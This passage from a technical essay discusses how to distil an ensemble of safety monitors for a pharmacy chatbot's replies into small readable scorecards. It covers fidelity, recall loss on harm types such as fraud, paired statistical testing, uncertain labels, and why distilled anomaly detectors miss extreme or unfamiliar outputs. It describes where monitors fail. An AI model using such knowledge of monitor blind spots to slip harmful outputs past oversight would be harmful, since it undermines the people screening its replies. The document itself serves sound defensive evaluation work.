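| Formality | 78.7% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Film reviews | 69.8% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Toxicity | 61.0% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm | 66.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% |
| Average | 71.7% | 86.0% | 88.8% |

Toxicity detection is the task closest to harm screening. The scorecard agreed with the classifier on 90.5% of the 600 test comments, and the five-variable rule's agreement was one percentage point lower. Many people would accept that loss for a rule they can read at a glance. But these figures don't separate missed toxic comments from false alarms, and a monitor with high overall fidelity can still miss harms.

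Quadrupling the toxicity scorecard from 16 to 64 variables raised its fidelity only to 90.8%. A scorecard with 16 sparse autoencoder features instead of words reached 93.3%, but those features had no names. The choice of inputs seems to have limited the scorecard's fidelity more than its length did.

As a control, Gao and colleagues kept the same 16 variables but fitted the weights to the true labels instead of the classifier's verdicts. Average fidelity was 88.7%, compared with 88.8% for the original scorecard. Much of the agreement therefore arises because the scorecard and the classifier are both usually right. A stricter test is whether the scorecard repeats the classifier's mistakes. On the 281 texts that the classifier got wrong, the original scorecard repeated 66.2% of the errors and the refitted one 63.7%.

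The control suggests that a teacher's verdicts can replace human labels when fitting the weights. This is encouraging for an engineer who only wants a working monitor, but less so for anyone who wants the rule to explain the teacher. The control also leaves one question open, because the classifier's verdicts had already determined which variables both scorecards could use.

### Running the rule without its teacher

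On its own, J-Miner's rule saves no compute, because its variables come from the classifier's activations. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a text reader, a model with 33 million parameters that predicts the 16 yes/no values from the text alone. The scorecard stays fixed and takes the predicted values as input, so the classifier no longer has to run.

A reader that learned only to predict the variables gave the combined system an average fidelity of 91.1%. A second version also learned the classifier's graded probabilities, through an extra output that Gao and colleagues removed after training. It reached 93.3%. They compared this with an opaque student that used the same small model to predict the classifier's verdict directly:

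| Task | Scorecard with text reader | Opaque student of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| Sentiment | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| Formality | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Film reviews | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| Toxicity | 89.8% | 88.5% |
| Sarcasm | 89.3% | 90.2% |
| Average | 93.3% | 92.8% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, so passing every verdict through a 16-variable scorecard did not measurably reduce fidelity on these tasks. The scorecard is readable, but the reader that supplies its inputs is opaque, and it gained fidelity partly by departing from the classifier's own variables, which matters to an auditor. The gain from 91.1% to 93.3% doesn't prove that graded targets are better than hard ones, because the first reader had not learned from the verdicts at all.

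To apply J-Miner to an ensemble, the engineer would replace the classifier's verdicts with the ensemble's and choose a model whose activations supply the variables. With the guard model, the rule could catch the fraud that C catches only if the guard's activations contained signs of fraud that the guard didn't act on. He could also collect variables from several members, but using the rule would then require running all of those members or having a reader for each. J-Miner's results don't cover either arrangement.

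### When a capable student still falls short

Stanton and colleagues found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) that a neural network student can fail to match its teacher even when it has the capacity to do so. The newer J-Miner results are consistent with this. The opaque student in those experiments could have represented far more complicated rules than a scorecard, yet it disagreed with its teacher on 7.2% of texts. It had at most 2,400 texts per task to learn from, and Weaver's results show how much a student can gain from more data.

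The cause of low fidelity is easier to find with a scorecard. Logistic regression has a single best solution for a given set of features and targets, and standard software finds it reliably, so an unlucky training run can't explain a poor result. If fidelity is low on new replies, the engineer can check whether it is also low on the transfer set. If it is, the features or the form of the rule are too limited. If it isn't, he needs more data or fewer features.

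### Freezing and testing the monitor

The engineer should split his data before he fits anything. He trains the student on one part, uses a second to choose the rule's length and threshold, and uses a third only once, for the final test. Near-duplicates must stay in the same part. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues optimised the prompts of individual verifiers, they grouped all answers to a question together before splitting, so that the same question could not appear in both training and testing. The pharmacy's chatbot probably gives many customers almost the same reply, so its engineer should group similar replies before splitting. Testing on the most recent month of logs is stricter still, because those logs include changes in what customers ask.

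The second part needs a random sample of harmless replies to set the threshold. If the engineer wants a 1% false positive rate, a sample of 10,000 should produce about 100 false alarms, and the true rate will then probably lie between 0.8% and 1.2%. He can't use the enriched replies for this because they include far too many borderline cases.

Before the final test, the engineer freezes the features, the weights and the threshold, as Gao and colleagues did. He must also freeze whatever model supplies the features. If the provider updates the guard model, the same feature may fire on different replies, which would change the monitor's behavior even though its rule is the same. If the final test reveals a fault and the engineer repairs it, those test replies have become training data, and he needs new ones to test the repair.

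## Measuring which harmful outputs are lost

The final test of a frozen monitor has to show how many of the harmful outputs that the ensemble catches are missed by the monitor, and what kinds of harm those missed outputs involve. Fidelity sets an upper bound on the loss, but when harmful outputs are rare, the bound is useful only if fidelity is close to perfect.

### How much recall fidelity can guarantee

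Let $f$ be the ensemble and $g$ the student, with 1 for "flag" and 0 for "pass", and let $\pi$ be the base rate. The student loses recall on harmful outputs that only the ensemble flags and gains it on those that only the student flags:

$$R(f)-R(g)=\Pr(f=1,\,g=0\mid\text{harmful})-\Pr(f=0,\,g=1\mid\text{harmful}).$$

This difference can't exceed the share of harmful outputs on which the two disagree. They also can't disagree on more harmful outputs than they disagree on in total, so

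$$|R(f)-R(g)|\;\le\;\frac{\Pr(f\ne g \text{ and harmful})}{\pi}\;\le\;\frac{1-\text{fidelity}}{\pi}.$$

Suppose an ensemble slightly better than the pharmacy's catches 180 of the 200 harmful replies among 100,000, a recall of 90%. A student with 99.9% fidelity disagrees with it on 100 replies. What that costs depends entirely on which replies they are:

| The 100 disagreements | Harmful replies the student catches | Recall |
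|---|---|---|
| All harmless | 180 | 90% |
| 60 of the ensemble's catches, 40 harmless | 120 | 60% |
| All catches | 80 | 40% |

The last row shows the 50-point loss that the formula allows, 0.001 / 0.002. In the middle row, the false positive rate might not change, because the 40 harmless disagreements could be 20 new false alarms and 20 old ones that disappeared.

To guarantee that the student loses at most 5 points of recall, its fidelity must be at least 99.99%, which allows ten disagreements in 100,000 replies. Below 99.82%, fidelity guarantees no recall, because more than 180 disagreements could include every harmful reply the ensemble catches. A guarantee for a single type of harm requires even higher fidelity. If 40 of the 200 harmful replies are fraud, ten disagreements could lower recall on fraud by 25 points, and limiting that loss to 5 points would allow only two disagreements.

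No readable student described so far comes near these figures. Most will do better than the worst case, because they have far more chances to disagree with the ensemble on harmless replies than on harmful ones. But fidelity doesn't show how much better, so the engineer has to count the harmful outputs each student loses.

### Comparing the monitors output by output

The engineer first sets both monitors to the same false positive rate on the same random sample of harmless replies. A scorecard with whole-number points may not be able to match a chosen rate exactly. If a threshold of 4 flags 0.7% of harmless replies and a threshold of 3 flags 1.6%, he can't set the scorecard to 1%. He can instead tighten the ensemble to 0.7%, because its scores are continuous.

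He then runs both monitors on the same labelled harmful outputs and records which of them flagged each one. Medical researchers compare two diagnostic tests in the same way. *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* describes the layout, which divides patients by whether they have the disease and then by the result of each test. For 400 harmful outputs, the engineer's table might look like this:

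| Type of harm | Outputs | Both flag | Only ensemble flags | Only student flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 150 | 136 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 84 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Medicine misuse | 100 | 78 | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| Fraud | 50 | 32 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 400 | 330 | 24 | 10 | 36 |

The ensemble's recall is 88.5% and the student's is 85%. The student misses 24 harmful outputs that the ensemble caught, which is the coverage loss, but it also catches 10 that the ensemble missed, so it catches only 14 fewer overall. The engineer should report both the coverage loss and the drop in recall, because catching the 10 doesn't help the people harmed by the 24.

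The McNemar test shows whether chance could explain the difference. It ignores outputs on which the monitors agree. If the monitors were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(24-10)^2}{34}=5.76,$$

which gives a p-value of 0.016. If the engineer treated the two recall figures as coming from separate samples, he would get 0.14 and might conclude that the student was as good as the ensemble.

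The version of the test matters when there are few disagreements. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact version misses real differences considerably more often than the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For nine losses and two gains, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.065 and the mid-p version gives 0.039.

A confidence interval shows how large the loss could plausibly be, which a p-value doesn't. Here the 95% interval for the fall in recall runs from 0.7 to 6.3 points. If the pharmacy can tolerate a fall of at most 5 points, this test hasn't shown that the student is good enough, because the true fall could be larger than that.

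The results for each type are more informative than the overall fall of 3.5 points. Recall on fraud falls from 88% to 64%, while the other three types together have 12 losses and 10 gains, which is no evidence of a difference. If the pharmacy tests 20 types separately at the 5% level, it should expect about one false warning even if the student is no worse on any type, so it should collect more test cases before changing the rule because of a single weak result.

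Finally, the engineer reads the 24 lost outputs. Because the monitor is readable, he can see how many points each output fell short of the threshold. If the fraud replies score 3 when the threshold is 4, changing a weight may recover them. If they score zero, no feature responds to them, and he needs to add one that does.

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) argues that anyone who distils a model should publish the result of this kind of comparison in a "Distillation Loss Statement". The statement would name the intended use, the abilities that matter for it, the losses observed and the losses accepted. The pharmacy's statement would say that the student misses 12 of the 44 fraud outputs that the ensemble caught, and why the company considers this acceptable. As a position paper, it offers no evidence that such statements improve decisions, but the required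 format would at least make the missed fraud outputs hard to leave out.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the student catches every harmful output in the test that the ensemble caught. If its true miss rate on such outputs is $p$, the chance that it misses none of $n$ independent ones is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is therefore about 10% with 30 outputs and 1% with 300. If the student misses one output, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, or 1.6% with 300.

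*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the same rule for drug trials in which no patient suffered a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies within subgroups, such as patients of one age group. The engineer therefore needs enough catches of each type of harmful output. If the distilled monitor lost none of 300 violence outputs, the engineer still wouldn't know how many fraud outputs it loses. Even if it lost none of the 44 fraud outputs that the ensemble caught, its true loss rate for fraud could still be as high as about 7%.

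The rule requires independent cases, and 300 near-identical replies about codeine are closer to one case than to 300. It also covers only outputs like those in the test, so results from 300 staged attacks can't be used to set an upper limit on losses in ordinary traffic.

To collect harmful replies that the ensemble catches, the engineer only needs to read the replies it flags. At a 1% false positive rate, the ensemble flags 1,178 replies a day, of which 180 are harmful, so finding 300 catches means reading about 2,000 flagged replies. Finding them in a random sample would mean reading about 167,000. If one catch in five is fraud, finding 300 fraud catches means reading about 9,800 flagged replies.

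Reading only flagged outputs isn't enough to measure recall, however, because nobody sees the harmful outputs that both monitors pass. In the example with 400 outputs, leaving out the 36 that neither monitor flags would raise the ensemble's apparent recall from 88.5% to 97.3%. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* analyses the same problem in cancer screening, where the size of the bias depends partly on how often two tests miss the same case. A student trained on the ensemble's verdicts will probably miss many of the same outputs. The engineer can count losses from flagged outputs alone, but he needs harmful outputs from other sources to estimate recall.

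### Which cases compressed models lose

Research on compressed image classifiers gives some reason to expect uneven losses. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied pruning, which deletes many of a network's weights, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and tested them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

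| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights deleted | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% deleted | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% deleted | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% deleted | 72.60% | 637 |
| 8-bit fixed-point quantization | 76.46% | 119 |

At a 5% significance level, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance alone, so 68 is weak evidence. The larger counts are harder to explain by chance. Deleting half the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one point but changed the relative accuracy of 170 classes. Some classes became more accurate, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

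Hooker and colleagues also examined photographs on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the full networks. A full network classified only about 40% of these correctly, compared with 77% of all test photographs. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these photographs and 9% of the others. If monitors behave similarly, the outputs on which student and ensemble disagree will include unusually many labelling errors as well as real losses.

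Later work found that distillation, like pruning, has uneven effects. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, trained small image classifiers on the graded scores of larger ones at different temperatures. A higher temperature spreads the teacher's probabilities more evenly across the possible answers. With one pair of networks on ImageNet, 314 classes differed significantly from the teacher in relative accuracy at a temperature of 2, but only 86 did at a temperature of 10. Student accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 70.8%. The higher temperature seems to have preserved more of the teacher's pattern of strengths and weaknesses, although the benefit disappeared at temperatures of 20 and above.

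Their test on text is closer to monitoring. A small language model learned from a larger one to recognise toxic social media posts, and Mohammadshahi and Ioannou compared its errors on posts about different racial groups. They took the larger of two gaps between groups, in recall and in false positive rate:

| Model | Accuracy | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 75.8% | 1.1 points |
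| Student, temperature 1 | 73.6% | 6.2 points |
| Student, temperature 9 | 73.7% | 3.0 points |

The two students are almost equally accurate, but one has twice the gap of the other. An engineer who compared only their accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

All these students and pruned networks were opaque. A scorecard with six features can account for far fewer unusual cases than a neural network, so its losses could plausibly be more concentrated, but neither study tested this.

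### What happened when Llama Guard 3 was the teacher

The closest evidence on harmful text comes from da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. Their teacher, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, labelled about 97,000 prompts, and several smaller models learned from its labels. They then tested teacher and students on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts:

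| Model | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | 77.1% | 10.3% |

DistilBERT appears to outperform its teacher, but it also flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues kept every threshold at 0.5, so the table doesn't show which model catches more at the same false positive rate. They had good reason not to tune the thresholds. Their development prompts were all harmful, so tuning on them would have favored lower thresholds without accounting for false positives.

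The Qwen student caught 4,078 harmful prompts and the teacher caught 4,241, a net difference of 163. The student might have missed 163 prompts that the teacher caught and caught no new ones, or missed 1,000 and caught 837 new ones. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues report neither the overlap nor the fidelity, so their results don't show how many of the teacher's catches the student missed.

To compare types of harm across all three models, they give F1 scores for 1,176 harmful prompts:

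| Type of harm | Prompts | Teacher | Qwen | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.703 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.482 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.631 | 0.646 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.671 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.416 | 0.366 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.309 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.323 |

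Qwen fell furthest below the teacher on self-harm, the rarest type in the training data, with about 1,300 prompts. DistilBERT lost hardly anything there and did worst on harmful advice, where Qwen matched the teacher. Which type of harm a student does worst on therefore depends on the student as well as on how rare the harm is, so the engineer can't predict it from the transfer set alone. A student can also match the teacher on a type that the teacher handles poorly. On the full set of test prompts, recall on harmful advice was only about 14%, for the teacher as well as for much smaller models. All these figures count a prompt flagged under the wrong type as an error, even though the monitor would still have blocked it.

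Giving rare types extra weight made a large difference. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues weighted the positive examples of each type by the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, up to a maximum of 12, so a self-harm prompt counted roughly eight times as much. When they removed these weights from a small neural network, its F1 score on self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196 and its overall recall fell from 48.7% to 26.0%. The false positive rate also fell, from 16.7% to 9.0%, so a lower threshold might have restored some of the recall. They trained each version only once, but the effect is large enough that the weights are worth trying on a scorecard.

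Two features of the study limit what the pharmacy can learn from it. The models screened users' prompts rather than a chatbot's replies, and 91% of the test prompts were harmful. That high share is why 99.4% of Qwen's flags were correct. If only 0.2% of the prompts had been harmful, with the same recall and false positive rate, fewer than 4% of its flags would have been correct.

### When the labels themselves are uncertain

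Counting lost harmful outputs requires knowing which outputs are harmful. Suppose 200 of 100,000 replies are harmful, and the language model labeling them mistakes 1% of the harmless replies for harmful ones. The replies labeled harmful will then include 998 harmless ones and at most 200 that are actually harmful. Recall computed from those labels would mostly measure how the monitors treat harmless replies.

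The quality of the labels also varies by type of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to judge whether a chatbot's replies were safe. In English, two judges gave the same verdict 92% of the time on replies to requests involving violence, crime and similar harms. They agreed 74% of the time on replies that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made automated decisions about people.

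Even 74% overstates the consistency on regulated advice. Two judges who each called 85% of replies safe at random would agree 74.5% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the judges scored 0.60 on violence and similar harms and −0.04 on regulated advice. The advice score is low partly because one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it at all. More careful reading wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about policy.

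Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so they couldn't tell which judge was right. The violence set also had only 56 requests, and the chatbot refused many of them, which made those responses easy to judge "safe". Still, a pharmacy should expect more doubtful labels on medical advice than on threats, so its measured losses on medical advice will be less reliable.

Uncertain labels make it difficult to tell a loss from a correction. When the student passes a reply that the ensemble flagged, it may have missed a harm or avoided a false alarm:

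| Disagreement | If the output is harmful | If the output is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ensemble flags | Loss | Corrected false alarm |
| Only the student flags | Corrected miss | New false alarm |

Engineers can't use the ensemble's verdicts to decide between the columns, because every correction would then count as an error. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues therefore took their test labels from the original datasets rather than from the teacher. They also corrected some of the teacher's known mistakes before training. For example, Llama Guard 3 often missed personal information, so they added that label to 1,711 prompts written to contain it. A student that learns such corrections will have lower fidelity to the teacher, as the engineer intends. However, the corrections didn't measurably improve the scores in their test.

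A third model isn't a reliable tie-breaker either. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* used a third test on 86 results where a new test for respiratory infections disagreed with an established one. The third test agreed with the new test 55 times and the established one 31 times. The researchers changed none of the results, because the third test could also be wrong and they had used it only on disagreements. Rechecking only the disagreements misses cases where both tests make the same mistake, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of such methods, advises against it because it gives biased estimates.

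The engineer should therefore give reviewers the disagreements mixed with a random sample of outputs on which the monitors agree, and hide which monitor flagged each one. At least two people should judge each output separately. Suppose the student passes 60 replies that the ensemble flagged, and both reviewers call 20 harmful and 28 harmless but split on the other 12. The coverage loss is then between 20 and 32 replies, and the engineer should report that range instead of forcing a majority. If most of the 12 concern medicine doses, the pharmacy has to decide what counts as harmful medical advice before anyone can say whether they belong in the coverage loss.

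## Distilling detectors of anomalous outputs

The paired test of coverage needs harmful outputs that reviewers have already labelled, but an ensemble may also include anomaly detectors, which are meant to catch outputs that nobody has thought to label. An anomaly detector learns what normal outputs look like, without needing labels of harm, and gives each new output an anomaly score that measures how much it differs from them.

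This makes the detector harder to distil. The student learns from the teacher's scores on old logs, but the most important outputs haven't happened yet. For example, the logs contain no replies in a language the pharmacy's chatbot has never used. Two students could match the detector on every logged reply, but if the chatbot then answered in a new language, one could flag the reply and the other could miss it. Fidelity on the logs therefore can't be used to tell which student is better.

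### How SUOD replaces a slow detector

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *SUOD*, describe a system for running large numbers of anomaly detectors faster. One of its three parts distils slow detectors into faster models:

1. Fit each detector on unlabelled data.
2. Record the anomaly score it gives each training example.
3. Train a random forest to predict these scores from the same features.
4. Use the forest instead of the detector to score new data.

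The forest takes less compute than the detector because it makes fewer comparisons for each new example. A nearest-neighbour detector scores an example by its distance to the closest training examples. With 50,000 stored replies and 20 features, that takes about a million feature comparisons. A forest of 100 trees, each ten levels deep, needs at most 1,000.

Zhao and colleagues tested six detectors on ten tabular datasets, training on 60% of the data and testing on the rest. They measured detection quality by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal example. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the ten datasets, the results were:

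| Detector | Original AUROC | Forest's AUROC | Datasets where the forest was worse | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.76 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Average nearest neighbour | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0 | – |
| Local outlier factor | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0 | – |
| Clustering-based | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0 | – |
| Feature bagging | 0.55 | 0.57 | 3 | 0.37 |
| Angle-based | 0.71 | 0.70 | 5 | 0.29 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the angle-based detector is a poor candidate for replacement, probably because its boundary is too complex for the forest to copy. Feature bagging, which runs a detector on random subsets of the features, also looks like a poor candidate. Zhao and colleagues describe the changes from replacing it as minor, but its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.45 on one dataset and from 0.83 to 0.46 on another. Fast detectors, such as isolation forests, should not be replaced either, because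 replacing them saves no time.

The improvements also need careful interpretation. On HTTP, a dataset with 0.4% anomalies, the nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.19, far worse than guessing, and the forest that replaced it had 0.85. A faithful copy would also have scored 0.19, so the forest did better by ranking examples differently from the detector. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the forest smooths over points that the detector had overfitted. But the improvement would barely help a monitor that can flag only a few outputs. When Zhao and colleagues took as many top-ranked examples as there were true anomalies, only 3% of them were anomalies, both before and after the replacement.

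Zhao and colleagues did not time this step separately, because they considered the speedup obvious from the number of operations. They did time the whole system on 123,720 pharmacy claims from the healthcare company IQVIA. Scoring took 2,815 seconds instead of 3,723, a reduction of 24%, but this also includes the effects of compressing the features and dividing the work more evenly between processors.

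Replacing a detector can have benefits besides speed. In an earlier *SUOD* paper, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2020) note that the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated an example is with how isolated its neighbours are, isn't designed to score new data. They also argue that the forest is easier to interpret because it shows which features matter most. But a list of important features doesn't give the rule behind a decision, and 100 trees are too many for a person to read at once. SUOD also replaces each slow detector with its own forest, so six detectors become six forests whose scores still have to be combined. An engineer who wants one readable monitor would have to train a single short tree or scorecard on the combined score, which neither paper tests.

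### Why a tree misses extreme values

Suppose a detector scores replies only by how many tablets a day they tell the customer to take. It was trained on ten replies, with the values 0 to 8 and 10, and each reply's score is the distance from its value to the nearest other value. The values 0 to 8 therefore score 1, and 10 scores 2. A decision tree can copy these scores exactly by checking whether the value is at most 9, giving a score of 1 if it is and 2 if it isn't.

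Then the chatbot tells someone to take 100 tablets a day. The detector gives this reply a score of 90, the distance from 100 to 10. The tree puts 100 in the same leaf as 10 and gives it a score of 2. If the pharmacy flags scores above 5, only the detector catches the reply, even though the tree matched the detector perfectly on the training data.

Adding more trees wouldn't help, because each leaf's score is an average of training scores and a forest averages its trees, so neither a tree nor a forest can give a score above the highest one in the transfer set. A scorecard with a positive weight on the number of tablets would keep giving higher scores as the number rose, but it would also score unusually low numbers below normal ones, which is wrong if a low dose is abnormal too.

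The engineer can fix this example by asking the detector to score invented values. If he adds 20, 50 and 100 with their scores of 10, 40 and 90, the tree can learn to flag large numbers. But he has to guess which values to try, and with 20 features there are far more unusual combinations than he could list.

### Rules that describe what is normal

A rule that describes normal outputs and flags everything else avoids the edge-leaf problem. *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability* (2019) extracts such rules from a one-class support vector machine, a detector that draws a boundary around normal data.

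The method groups the examples that the detector classifies as normal and puts a box around each group. A box sets a lower and an upper limit for every feature. If a box also contains examples that the detector classifies as anomalous, the method divides the data into more groups, until the boxes contain only normal examples or it reaches a maximum number of attempts. The limits of each box form a rule. In the tablet example, the rule might be "normal if the number is between 0 and 10", which flags 100 even though the examples included no large numbers.

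Boxes can still miss unusual combinations. A child's age and an adult's dose may each be within the normal limits, but the two together are dangerous. The method would detect this only if the data contained an anomalous example inside the box. The problem gets worse with more features. If the normal region is round and just fits inside its box, it fills 79% of the box with two features but only 0.25% with ten. The rules would classify an output in the rest of the box as normal even though the detector would flag it. The rules also get longer, since a box with 20 features has 40 limits.

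### What averaging hides

Even on familiar outputs, a student can lose information that helps detect anomalies. Suppose three members all score one reply 0.5, but score another 0, 0.5 and 1. Both replies average 0.5, so a student trained on averages learns to treat them alike, even though the members agree that the first is a borderline case and disagree completely about the second.

Disagreement matters because models trained on the same data tend to agree on familiar inputs and to differ on unfamiliar ones. A common way to measure it uses entropy, which for a yes/no question with probability $p$ is

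$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is 1 bit at $p=0.5$ and 0 when the answer is certain. For $M$ members with probabilities $p_m$ and average $\bar p$, the disagreement is

$$H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m).$$

For the first reply, the disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the second, the members' entropies are 0, 1 and 0, which average 1/3, so the disagreement is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67 bits.

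In an ensemble of specialists, members can also disagree because a reply is outside some members' expertise. If the two general guards each score a reply 0.1 and the fraud classifier scores it 0.9, the disagreement is 0.48 bits, even if the reply is a familiar type of fraud. A student trained to predict the disagreement could still flag this reply, but its score wouldn't distinguish it from a new kind of reply.

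### Training the student on the spread

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) trains a student to predict how the members' predictions are distributed, as well as their average. For a yes/no question, the student outputs two positive numbers, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. The average prediction is $\alpha_1/(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$, and a larger sum means the members agree more closely. If both numbers are 50, the members' predictions typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.05, compared with about 0.35 if both are 0.5. Training adjusts these numbers to make the members' actual predictions as probable as possible.

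On artificial data, the student reproduced the ensemble's uncertainty near the training examples but was wrongly confident in some areas farther away. Malinin and colleagues sampled a ring of distant points, had the ensemble score them, and added them to the transfer set. This corrected the uncertainty and raised the error rate only from 12.47% to 12.50%.

They also tested whether the students could recognise unfamiliar photographs. Each teacher was an ensemble of 100 image classifiers. The table gives AUROC for distinguishing images like those the models were trained on from images in LSUN, a collection of scenes that no model saw in training. The last column shows results when the transfer set also included images from another dataset. The scores use disagreement for the ensemble and for the students that learned its spread, and ordinary uncertainty for the other two.

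| Familiar images | One network | Ensemble | Student of the average | Student of the spread | Student of the spread, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.913 | 0.944 | 0.890 | 0.922 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.756 | 0.884 | 0.738 | 0.838 | 0.865 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.675 | 0.693 | 0.687 | 0.704 | 0.703 |

On both CIFAR datasets, a student trained on the ensemble's average, which is the usual way to distill, did worse at this task than a single network. On CIFAR-100, the student trained on the spread kept 64% of the ensemble's advantage over a single network, or 85% with the extra images. The extra images also raised the score of the student trained on the average from 0.738 to 0.806 on that dataset, so learning the spread doesn't account for all of the improvement.

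Students trained to predict the ensemble's spread tended to overstate uncertainty on unfamiliar images. This didn't harm how they ranked images, but applying the ensemble's threshold to a student would flag too many of them.

### Whether the spread survives on harder tasks

The original training method fails when there are many possible answers, because the least likely ones dominate the training. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, solved this by first summarising the members' predictions as a single distribution and training the student to match it. A monitor with two verdicts is unlikely to need the correction, but their experiments include text. They distilled ten models that translate English into German and tested whether uncertainty could separate ordinary English sentences from four kinds of unfamiliar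 input:

| Unfamiliar input | One model | Ensemble | Student of the average | Student of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English with shuffled words | 0.807 | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.971 |
| Transcribed speech | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.759 | 0.785 |
| German | 0.328 | 0.824 | 0.354 | 0.709 |
| French | 0.271 | 0.736 | 0.156 | 0.601 |

The student trained on the ensemble's average scored 0.156 on French, which means it was usually more confident about French than about the English it had learned to translate. The student trained on the ensemble's spread did much better but still fell well short of the ensemble on both foreign languages. It also fell well short on ImageNet-O, the hardest set of unfamiliar photographs, where it scored 0.532, compared with 0.627 for the ensemble and 0.507 for a single network. On the other three photograph sets, the student of the average did slightly better than the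 student of the spread.

Training a student to match the spread of the ensemble's predictions can also make its ordinary predictions worse. *Ensemble Distillation Approaches for Grammatical Error Correction* (2020) found that a student trained this way performed poorly by itself. Using one student for the corrections and another for the uncertainty worked well, but it requires running two models.

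Anomaly scores aren't always probabilities, so the original method may not apply to them directly. *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (2020) extends it to other kinds of output by having the student predict the distribution of the numbers that the ensemble members produce.

Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the spread more simply, by the lowest and highest probability that any member gives. The reply with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 would have a range of 0 to 1, and the one with three scores of 0.5 would have no range. In a test with CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, the student reached an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.909 for a student trained by Malinin and colleagues' method and 0.900 for the ensemble of five. The comparison with the ensemble isn't fair, because Wang and colleagues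 calculated the ensemble's uncertainty with a different formula.

All these students are opaque neural networks, but the range would be the easiest measure of spread to put in a readable monitor. The engineer could fit one scorecard to the members' lowest score and another to their highest, and flag a reply for review when the two scorecards give results that are far apart. But one erratic member could widen the range on many harmless replies, so he should check how often this happens before relying on the range.

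### Comparing with a student that had no teacher

A distilled student may detect anomalies well for reasons unrelated to its teacher. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (Abbasi, 2026) tested this by training the same small network with and without a teacher. The networks identified which of 102 web services had produced encrypted internet traffic, and Abbasi also tested whether they could recognise when traffic came from a service left out of training.

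Learning the spread made the student worse at detection than training without a teacher, by both scores tested. With a score calculated from the network's final outputs, the teacher, an ensemble of five networks, had an AUROC of 0.836, the student trained without a teacher had 0.835, and the student that learned the spread had 0.742. With the highest probability the network gives to any service as the score, the figures were 0.868, 0.844 and 0.835 respectively.

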